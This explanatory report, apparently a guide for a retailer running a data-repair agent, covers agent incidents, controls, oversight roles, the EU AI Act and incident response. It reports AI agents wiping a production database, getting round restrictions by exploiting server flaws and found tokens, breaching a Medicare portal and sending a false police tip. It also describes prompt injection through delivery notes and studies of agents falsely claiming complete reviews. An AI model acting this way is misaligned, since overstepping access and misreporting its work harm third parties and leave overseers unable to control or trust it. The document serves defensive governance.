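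According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, a developer on Reddit reported on 28 July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had reset the live database of a personal project. The developer wrote that they had decided to try Claude Code and that it wiped everything within ten minutes. Cheaper models had worked on the same project without resetting the database.

The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) retells the post in more detail. The developer had connected the agent directly to the production database and let it run commands and repair the database's structure by itself. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing that structure. One Prisma command compares two versions of a structure using a disposable database that it can empty and rebuild. The agent gave the command the address of the production database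 instead.

Prisma reset all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared entirely because the outdated instructions Prisma used for the rebuild didn't include them. Within minutes the agent stopped, checked the damage and told the developer it was at fault. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

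All of this comes from one pseudonymous post, and the later write-ups seem to add no independent evidence. The mechanism is believable, though, because Prisma is supposed to empty the disposable database. The mistake is also hard for an approver to catch, because the command's name suggests a harmless comparison and only one argument, an address, made it destructive.

In a similar, earlier case in July 2025, an AI coding tool from Replit wiped a software company's database and then generated an apology (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*).

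A call sent to the wrong environment looks like any other valid command in the records. A reviewer can recognise the mistake only by knowing which address belonged to production, so the audit record should name the environment, and the platform rather than the agent should supply that name.

The most effective control is to give the agent no credential that can write to production, as in the permissions set out for the retailer. Telling the agent in its prompt that it is in the test environment is much weaker, partly because the statement may be false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the open internet.

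Narrow permissions can't protect production if a person grants an agent access to it to save time. An agent with narrow permissions can also mistake the test copy for production, repair it, see the tests pass and report that production works.

### What a collection of incidents can show

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* presents 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. The collection is good evidence that such failures happen outside laboratories, and individual cases can help the retailer decide what to test for. If several involve deleted backups, for example, the retailer should check its own backups.

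It can't show how often agents cause damage, because nobody knows how many runs went without incident in addition to the 188. It also can't show which failures are most common, because some are more likely to be noticed and reported. The owner of a deleted database notices at once and has a good story to tell, but a refund counted twice may never be discovered. Public posts about agents also tend to come from small developers, as in the July case, since organizations such as banks have good reasons not to publicize their failures.

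Cyera's total depends on how it searched, what it counted as damage, whether it merged several reports of one event, and whether it checked the reports with the people affected. A reader should look for this information before repeating the total. Cyera sells data security software, including a product called Agent Guardian, so it gains customers if companies worry about their agents. Cases with a named source are still worth considering, but the total shouldn't have much influence on a decision about what to buy.

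### Routes the tool server doesn't see

An agent with a command line can bypass the tool server, as the PocketOS agent did with a token it found in a file. This can happen without an attacker, when something blocks the agent's task and it looks for another way to finish.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) sorts several cases into four groups: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and getting around limits in a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

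Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish the task as given. When a university's analysis tool returned an error in one evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw on the university's server and used it to complete the calculation. In another, Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens and queried a local government's map server directly. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

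Later in October, Anthropic confirmed that Claude had obtained Georgia's aggregate voter counts from behind a paywall without human authorisation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall*. Claude didn't reach the voter registration system or change any records.

Anthropic judges that its October cases had minimal impact. The cases come from its own evaluations and internal use, so they don't show how often a customer's agent would do the same. But the situation is familiar on a data platform. If the retailer's agent is denied access to a warehouse table, it may keep trying by searching for a colleague's password, an old export or an unprotected copy.

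In the tool server's log, this may appear only as a refusal with nothing after it. If the agent stayed on the platform, the platform history will show a query under an account the agent shouldn't have. If it went elsewhere, the retailer may have only the host's trace, which somebody has to read. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, Anthropic found these events by going back through existing transcripts of its evaluations.

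The best protection is to run the agent on an isolated machine that holds no other credentials and can reach only approved addresses. The host can also end the task and alert a person when the agent keeps trying after a refusal. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar control for the company's own tests, a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts someone.

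After the October cases, Anthropic also built tools to detect and block this behaviour, and they stopped every reported case in the company's tests, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Blocking known cases is a minimum, and it is little evidence that the tools would stop a new workaround. Anthropic is also correcting training environments that rewarded models for getting around restrictions, which may help more in the long run because it addresses the cause.

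Even an isolated agent has to connect to some services. Any service on the approved list may have a flaw or give out more access than its owner intended, and the retailer can't inspect other companies' servers.

### Instructions hidden in data

The agent reads data and instructions as one stream of text, so anyone who can write to a table or log that it reads can try to give it instructions. This attack is called prompt injection. Customers fill in the retailer's delivery notes and anyone can open a support ticket, so an attacker can try it without an account on the data platform.

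The harm from a malicious instruction depends on what the agent can do. An instruction to email the customer table fails if the agent cannot send email. An instruction to exclude a certain group of orders as tests is more dangerous, because excluding test orders is a normal part of cleaning data and the agent has permission to propose it.

Every call in the record will be one the agent was allowed to make, under its own identity. The sign of an attack is a change in the agent's task, such as when a job to repair a price column suddenly involves refunds. To explain the change, an investigator needs the text the model read just before it, which the retailer may already have deleted.

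No filter can reliably separate instructions from data, because a delivery note such as "leave it with the neighbour" is legitimately both. The retailer can limit the agent's exposure by withholding free-text columns from repairs that don't need them and by replacing the text of support tickets with a few fixed fields. Above all, it can assume that some instruction will eventually get through, and deny any agent that reads outsiders' text access to tools that publish, delete or send.

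Limits on the tools themselves are useful but can fail too. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic restricts some of its web tools, partly to block injection attacks, and that several Claude models got around those limits.

Even with all these measures, an attacker can still influence the agent's judgement within its normal work. The main defence is the engineer who reviews the proposed change, and that engineer will probably approve a plausible line of SQL that excludes "test orders". If the agent copies a hidden instruction into its notes or a code comment, a later agent will also read it from what looks like a trusted source.

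### Permitted calls that break a rule together

Suppose the retailer requires customers' personal details to stay in the warehouse. The agent may read the raw orders, with names and addresses masked, and may propose code changes at the code host, which another company runs. After fixing `orders_clean`, the agent adds a test file with five sample orders, as a careful engineer might. One order's delivery note says "leave with Mrs Khan at number 14". The read and the code change were both permitted, but together they broke the rule by copying Mrs Khan's name and house number into a version history outside the company.

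(Starting a job with borrowed authority is a simpler case of the same thing, since the agent may start the job but not write the table.)

Each record looks normal on its own. The warehouse log shows an authorised query, and the code host shows an authorised proposal. A reviewer can find the leak only by joining the two records on their trace identifier and then reading the file.

A rule based on what the task has already read can prevent some of these cases. Once the agent reads a column labelled private, the tool server marks the task and then holds any call that would send content outside until a person approves it. Alternatively, two agents can split the work. One reads the data but has no tools that can send content outside, while the other writes the code and receives only column types and totals from the first.

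Both approaches have drawbacks. The retailer's agent has to read order data and then propose code in nearly every repair, so a strict rule would hold almost all of them for approval, and the engineer would soon approve them by habit. Splitting the work makes some faults harder to find, because the agent writing the code can't look at the odd value that caused the failure. Neither approach covers a combination spread over several tasks, in which one agent saves rows to the scratch schema on Monday and another includes them in a file on Thursday. Every version also depends on somebody having labelled the column as private, and few people would think to do that for delivery notes.

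### A final report that misstates the work

The engineer wakes to a message saying that the agent has fixed the fault, checked every downstream table and found no other problems, but often the agent has not checked every table.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models on five file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service. All the files fit within each model's context window. The researchers compared each final report with the log of what the agent had opened, and counted a file as read if the model had received at least one line found only in that file.

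In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. It explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those incomplete runs and didn't mention the unopened files in another 27.5%. Stronger models were also unreliable. Claude Fable 5 opened every file in 47 of 100 runs, more than any other model, but claimed a complete review in 39 of the other 53.

Smyth and colleagues found that agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything. They make no claim about the agents' intent, and a model judged the wording of the reports, so individual verdicts may be wrong. The agents were reviewing files rather than repairing pipelines, but a pipeline agent's report that "I checked every downstream table" would be a very similar claim.

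*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that reported success when the state of the system showed otherwise. In one benchmark, this happened in 44–52% of cases where only the agent could act on the system, and in 3% where an independent process could verify its actions. The gap is large, though the two kinds of task may differ in other ways. The study also found that models used as judges tend to take confident wording as evidence that the agent finished, so asking a second model to grade the agent's report is a poor check.

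This is the easiest failure to detect, because the retailer already has the evidence. If the agent reports that it checked `finance_report` but the platform history contains no query on that table, the claim is false. As with approval requests, a program can fill in the facts from the records and leave the agent to add only its explanation. Having the agent list what it didn't check also helps, although that list may be incomplete too.

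Agents sometimes report their own mistakes. The one that reset the database in July did so within minutes. The claims that remain hard to check are judgements, such as "no other tables are affected" or "the blanks are harmless". A query in the history proves that the agent looked at a table, but not that it understood the contents.

### Which failures the controls stop

In the table, "prevents" means the control stops the failure before anyone relies on the result, and "detects" means it only makes the failure visible afterwards. Compute limits have no column because they cap how much compute a failure can use but don't make its result more correct.

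| Failure | Narrow permissions and isolation | Verifier and approval on a data branch | Comparing the agent's records with platform history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure that a test covers | Neither | Prevents | Neither |
| Wrong figure that no test covers | Neither | Neither, unless the approver notices | Neither |
| Production mistaken for test | Prevents, if the agent has no production credential | Neither, if the agent can write to production directly | Detects |
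| Same load run twice | Neither | Prevents, if a test compares the result with the source | Detects |
| Source sends duplicates under new numbers | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Hidden instruction to act outside the agent's permissions | Prevents | Neither | Detects the refused call |
| Hidden instruction to make a plausible change | Neither | Neither, unless the approver notices | Neither |
| Unseen route to the data platform | Prevents, if no other credential is within reach | Neither | Detects |
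| Unseen route to an outside system | Prevents, if the network blocks it | Neither | Neither |
| Permitted calls that together break a rule | Prevents some, if one agent never holds both permissions | Neither, unless the approver notices | Detects, if someone looks for the combination |
| False report of what the agent did | Neither | Neither | Detects |
| Wrong judgement in the report | Neither | Neither, unless the approver notices | Neither |

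## Who is responsible for the agent, its limits and its records

Several of these failures come to light only if an approver notices 3,120 blank totals, or if somebody joins two logs and reads a test file. Unless the retailer decides who is responsible for these checks, the engineers and the finance department may each assume that the other is checking the totals.

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that companies tend to point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A list of job titles isn't enough. The evidence should include the reviewer's name, what that person may decide, what should make them intervene, whom they contact next, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

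### Seven roles

| Role | What the person decides | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent owner | What the agent is for, which model and instructions it uses, whether it stays in service | Head of data engineering |
| Data owner | Who may use a table and what its figures mean | Finance manager for `revenue_daily` and `finance_report`, head of online sales for the raw orders |
| Platform administrator | How to set up the permissions and limits that others have agreed | Platform engineer |
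| Budget holder | How much the agent may spend | Head of technology |
| Approver | Whether a particular change may reach production | A second data engineer |
| Security responder | How to contain an incident, and who can use the log storage | IT security lead |
| Independent auditor | Whether the records show that everyone followed the rules | Internal auditor or outside accountant |

The data owner's role is the easiest to neglect because engineers can do most of the work without a data owner. But some questions, such as which day a refund counts against, are for the finance manager to answer.

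Agents can help with much of this work, as Meta's do with access requests, but a person should be responsible for each decision. The agent owner is also responsible for repairs that the agent starts without an engineer's request, such as one at 02:00.

### Who may decide what

| Decision | Who decides | Who carries it out | Who must not decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant access to a table | Data owner | Platform administrator | Agent owner |
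| Raise a compute or spending limit | Budget holder | Platform administrator | Agent owner, on-call engineer |
| Approve a production run that the agent starts | Approver | Program that enforces approvals | Whoever requested or wrote the change |
| Stop the agent | Anyone in the seven roles, or the on-call engineer | The same person | – |
| Restart it after an incident | Agent owner and security responder together | Platform administrator | Either of them |
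| Read its full logs | Security responder for a stated reason, auditor during an audit | Security responder | Agent owner, platform administrator |
| Change log retention | Security responder and data owner together | Security responder | Agent owner, platform administrator |

Stopping the agent should be much easier than restarting it. If someone stops it needlessly, the finance department gets a day-old report. But if an engineer has to find a manager to authorize a stop, the agent may keep writing to the wrong database in the meantime.

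Someone must be able to raise limits at night, when the budget holder is asleep. The retailer could let the on-call engineer double the $5 model limit once a night, with an automatic message to the budget holder. Any further increase would wait until morning.

The agent owner needs some records to debug the agent, but a redacted copy of the traces is usually enough. The auditor should hear about any change to log retention but shouldn't decide on it, because the auditor would later have to judge that decision.

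### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means dividing a process so that no one person can both do something wrong and hide it. For an agent, different people should have the power to change its permissions, approve its work and control its records. Someone with all three powers could temporarily give the agent access to the payroll table, approve a job that copies the table, and then delete the records.

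The retailer's repair breaks this rule in a small way, because the on-call engineer both asked for the fix and approved it. That is probably acceptable for a type conversion that the verifier has also tested. It is a poor arrangement for a change to how the company counts revenue, because the engineer could ask for a convenient definition and approve it without anyone else reading it. A second person, preferably the finance manager, should approve any change to what the figures mean.

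Separating duties also limits what the agent can do with stolen credentials. The PocketOS agent found a token with access to everything in the account. If no single person at the retailer can change permissions, publish tables and delete logs, an agent that finds one person's password can't do all three either.

Agents can undermine the arrangement too. If one engineer has an agent write a change and another has an agent review it, the code host will show an author and an approver even though neither person has read the code.

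### What a small team can do

A company with two data engineers can't assign each of the seven roles to a different person, but it can still separate the three powers. One engineer builds the agent and keeps its permissions in a file in the code repository. A deployment job applies changes to that file only after the second engineer approves them. The second engineer also approves the agent's production changes and responds to security incidents. The finance manager is the data owner and budget holder, and an outside accountant examines the records once or twice a year.

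The logs go to a separate cloud account with a retention lock, which stops anyone from shortening the period. The finance manager holds that account's administrator login and doesn't need to understand SQL to keep it safe. As in the decision table, any change to retention needs both the data owner (here, the finance manager) and the security responder (the second engineer).

If something breaks while one engineer is working alone, an emergency account with wider permissions helps, provided that it expires after a few hours, each use notifies the finance manager, and the other engineer reviews the incident on the next working day. A company with only one engineer can do little more than have an outsider review permission changes and a sample of the agent's work each month, which may detect a problem but won't prevent it.

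These arrangements fail if two people collude, or if the second engineer approves whatever the first sends. The latter is much more likely in a team of friends.

### When several agents share the work

Responsibility can also get lost among agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents that used the same model. In each team, a project manager split the task into eight parts for eight coders, which could not message one another.

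In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They could not meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average would still be $1,445. The agents had to choose between safety and cost, and the researchers measured safety as the share of sepsis cases caught.

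The team's program caught about 59 percentage points less than the single agent's with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested. The gap was 35–36 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 5 with Opus 4.1, and only about 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and was 12–17 points with the other models. A team's behaviour on one task therefore does not reliably predict its behaviour on another.

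Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who don't help because others are present. Agents in teams ran the complete program less often, and when they saw harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference was 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, found harm and tried to fix it. These behaviours explained much less of the gap in the recommender task, and were a consistent explanation only for Opus 4.7.

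It didn't reliably help to have agents review one another's code, to give the reviewers safety instructions, or to tell every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, raising the average sepsis score by 26 points over the ordinary team. A safety specification written by the project manager raised it by 15 points, and the two together raised it by 32. The combination was also the most reliable remedy in the recommender task, although it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6.

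Data work is fairly similar in one respect. If the retailer has one agent rebuild `orders_clean`, another add refunds and a third write tests, each can do its part correctly while refunds are still counted twice in `revenue_daily`. An agent assigned to run the whole pipeline and compare the final totals with the sources would be more likely to notice the error.

But the study tested only Claude models, and its software tasks forced a choice between two stated goals. A pipeline repair more often has a right answer that the agent misses, and a more cautious agent won't necessarily find it. The link between the agents' behaviour and the scores is also a statistical association, based on another model's reading of the transcripts.

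The remedy is also hard to reconcile with separation of duties, because the successful safety lead could edit everything, while reviewers who could only request changes helped much less. One solution is to have the lead agent work on a data branch, where it can edit any transformation but can't change the verifier or merge into production. This exact arrangement is untested, and the retailer still needs a human approver.

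### How the Singapore Consensus divides the duties

A retailer rarely builds everything itself. The model comes from one company, the agent perhaps from another, and the warehouse from a third. The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. In its companion report on managing agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) divide the duties for keeping an agent auditable as follows:

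| Who | Duty |
|---|---|
| Agent developer | Build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including rejected plans, and let users inspect what the agent did for them |
| Deployer | Adapt the logging to its own use, protect the logs and make tampering evident, and set up monitoring and alerts |
| Whoever runs the orchestration layer | Keep the records coherent across agents and organisations |

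The orchestration layer here is the software that coordinates several agents, not the orchestrator that starts the retailer's jobs. If the retailer buys an agent and runs it alone, the retailer is only the deployer. If its engineers write the agent around a purchased model, the retailer is also the developer and has to build the logging itself. If a vendor's agent hands part of a repair to the retailer's own agent, the company running the orchestration layer has to pass the trace identifier from one agent to the other.

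Bengio and colleagues divide responsibility for permissions similarly. They say the developer should tie permissions to the current task, the deployer should set the points where an agent needs fresh authorisation, and the cloud platform should supply isolated environments for agents to run in. They also want model developers to signal material changes to a model so that deployers can recheck the agent's identity and credentials.

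The division of responsibilities leaves a gap for data work because it gives cloud platforms duties for permissions and identity but none specifically for auditability, although the platform history is often the only detailed record that the agent can't influence. A retailer that depends on that history should specify its contents, delay and retention period in the contract. The report is guidance, so agent vendors are not legally required to follow it.

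### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's logging and oversight duties discussed here apply only to high-risk systems. These systems include AI in certain regulated products (Annex I) and the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of the Annex III fields.

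The retailer's agent, which repairs sales tables, almost certainly falls outside all the high-risk categories. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be high-risk. It is harder to classify an agent that repairs a table another program uses to rank applicants. The ranking program is the clearer candidate for high-risk status, and the agent's status depends largely on the purpose its provider intended. Even if the agent isn't high-risk, it can affect whether the retailer meets its duties for the ranking program. Under Article 26, a company that controls the input data for a high-risk system must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative, and an agent could make the data unrepresentative by dropping rows it can't convert.

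For systems that are covered, the main duties are:

| Article | Who has the duty | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent, trained people with enough authority to oversee it; monitor it; keep the logs under its control for at least six months; suspend use and report when it presents a risk |

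*Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a provider roughly as whoever develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A company that builds its own high-risk agent is therefore both provider and deployer and has all four sets of duties.

According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, Article 14 lists five things the overseer must be able to do, starting with understanding what the system can and can't do and detecting when it goes wrong. An approval button alone is not enough, because an engineer who sees only "retry job 4417" could hardly meet that standard.

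The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to report a serious incident immediately to the provider, and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

BigQuery's 30-day default for data access logs would fall short of the six-month minimum if the Act covered those logs, and its 180-day job history would miss the minimum by a few days. The retailer would also need to reconsider its plan to delete full prompts after 30 days. Bernstein's *EU AI Act Article 12 evidence pack*, a software vendor's documentation, mentions a ten-year period for high-risk systems, but in the Act that period applies to technical documentation, not to these logs.

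None of these duties applies yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the duties for the Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in the regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

### Technical standards and financial reporting

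Two technical standards cover the same matters in more detail. ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging by AI systems and was at the draft stage in 2025. The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. A European standard gives a company a legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act only after the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Anyone planning to rely on either standard should check its current status first.

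Work on agent identity in the United States is also at an early stage. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026. NIST's cybersecurity centre has published a paper on how identification, authentication and authorisation should apply to agents. Bengio and colleagues treat this work as part of a wider move towards agents that act on a person's behalf while remaining identifiable as agents. Identifying the agent would address the weakness in dbt's records, which name only the user. NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, though a large customer may require it by contract.

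For many companies, the rules on financial reporting will matter sooner. Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the management of listed companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting every year. In practice, auditors check who can change the programs behind the figures, whether someone tested and approved each change, and who can put it into production, although the Act doesn't prescribe a procedure for changing a pipeline. For financial years starting in 2026 or later, the UK Corporate Governance Code asks boards to declare whether their material controls were effective, or to explain why they haven't made that declaration.

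These rules concern the figures, so if `finance_report` feeds the published accounts, a change by an agent needs the same evidence as a change by an engineer. The retailer's November records would then be a problem with its outside auditor as well as an internal one, because no approval named the code version. If the finance department only uses the report to watch daily sales and prepares the accounts from a separate ledger, the agent is probably outside the scope of these controls. The finance manager should establish which case applies before the agent starts work, because engineers often don't know how their tables are used.

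### What to do when something goes wrong

Suppose an alert at 03:10 shows that the agent has found a colleague's password and used it to write directly to `revenue_daily`. The retailer would work through the following steps:

1. **Stop the agent and its running jobs.** The on-call engineer ends the agent's session and switches off whatever would start a new one. Jobs that the agent has already started will keep running, so the engineer also looks for queries and jobs under every account it could have used, including the colleague's. Work on a data branch can stop at once, but it may be safer to let a production job finish if it is running approved code on good data.
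2. **Revoke the credentials.** The security responder suspends (but doesn't delete) the agent's accounts, changes the colleague's password, and cancels existing sessions and tokens, because some remain valid after a password change.
3. **Preserve the records.** The responder copies the records that expire soonest, such as the host's traces and Snowflake's seven-day query history, and pauses automatic deletion. Failed branches and the agent's machine should stay as they are.
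4. **Find the affected tables.** The platform administrator starts from the earliest bad write and follows the lineage to everything built from it. Lineage won't include a spreadsheet that someone downloaded, so the data owner also needs the list of people who opened or exported the report.
5. **Restore.** The administrator returns all affected tables to the same moment in a separate schema, adds the good orders that have arrived since, and runs the verifier before publishing them.
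6. **Notify.** The data owner tells everyone who used the wrong figures. The security responder contacts the agent's vendor, any other company whose system the agent touched, and the authorities if the law requires it.
7. **Change the control.** The agent owner removes the cause, in this case by moving the agent to a machine that holds no other credentials. Someone then repeats the failed action as a test before the agent goes back into service.

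Revoking credentials comes before copying the logs because a working credential might let the agent delete them. Copying comes before restoring because a restore can overwrite the evidence. Notification is the step most likely to move earlier in the sequence. Under EU and UK data protection law, a company normally has 72 hours from learning of a personal data breach to report it to the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Time the administrator spends repairing `revenue_daily` counts toward those 72 hours.

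### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking up medical spending during an internal evaluation broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from Australian parliamentary documents. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, it found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password. It read internal files and wrote a small test file.

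| Stage (Australian dates) | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach on 19 June until OpenAI's security team had documented it, by 12 August | 54 |
| Until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September | 29 |
| Until the news reached the prime minister's office | 9 |

OpenAI said it delayed giving notice of the breach after discovering it because it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister during the delay, on 1 September, and did not mention the breach, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026).

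OpenAI then wrote to a public inbox for security tips, which the agency checked once a day. Nobody saw the email for almost 36 hours, and a weekend followed before staff began to validate it. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. For more than a month after OpenAI documented the flaw, another attacker could apparently have used it.

The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor. Better notification rules would have shortened only the last 38 of the 92 days. The longest delay occurred because neither OpenAI nor the agency noticed the breach when it happened.

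Still, those 38 days were the easiest to avoid, because someone already knew. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that companies currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents, and that both would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz. In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the case, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no duty and set no start date. The government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies that don't report cybersecurity incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's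 Medicare breach* (2026).

The retailer could be on either side of such a case. If its own agent gets into a supplier's system, the security responder should phone someone there and follow up in writing, without waiting for a complete explanation. If a vendor's agent damages the retailer's tables, the retailer will want the same treatment, so its contract with the vendor could require notice to a named contact within 24 hours of the first credible sign. That contact needs a deputy, and someone has to read the security inbox at weekends.
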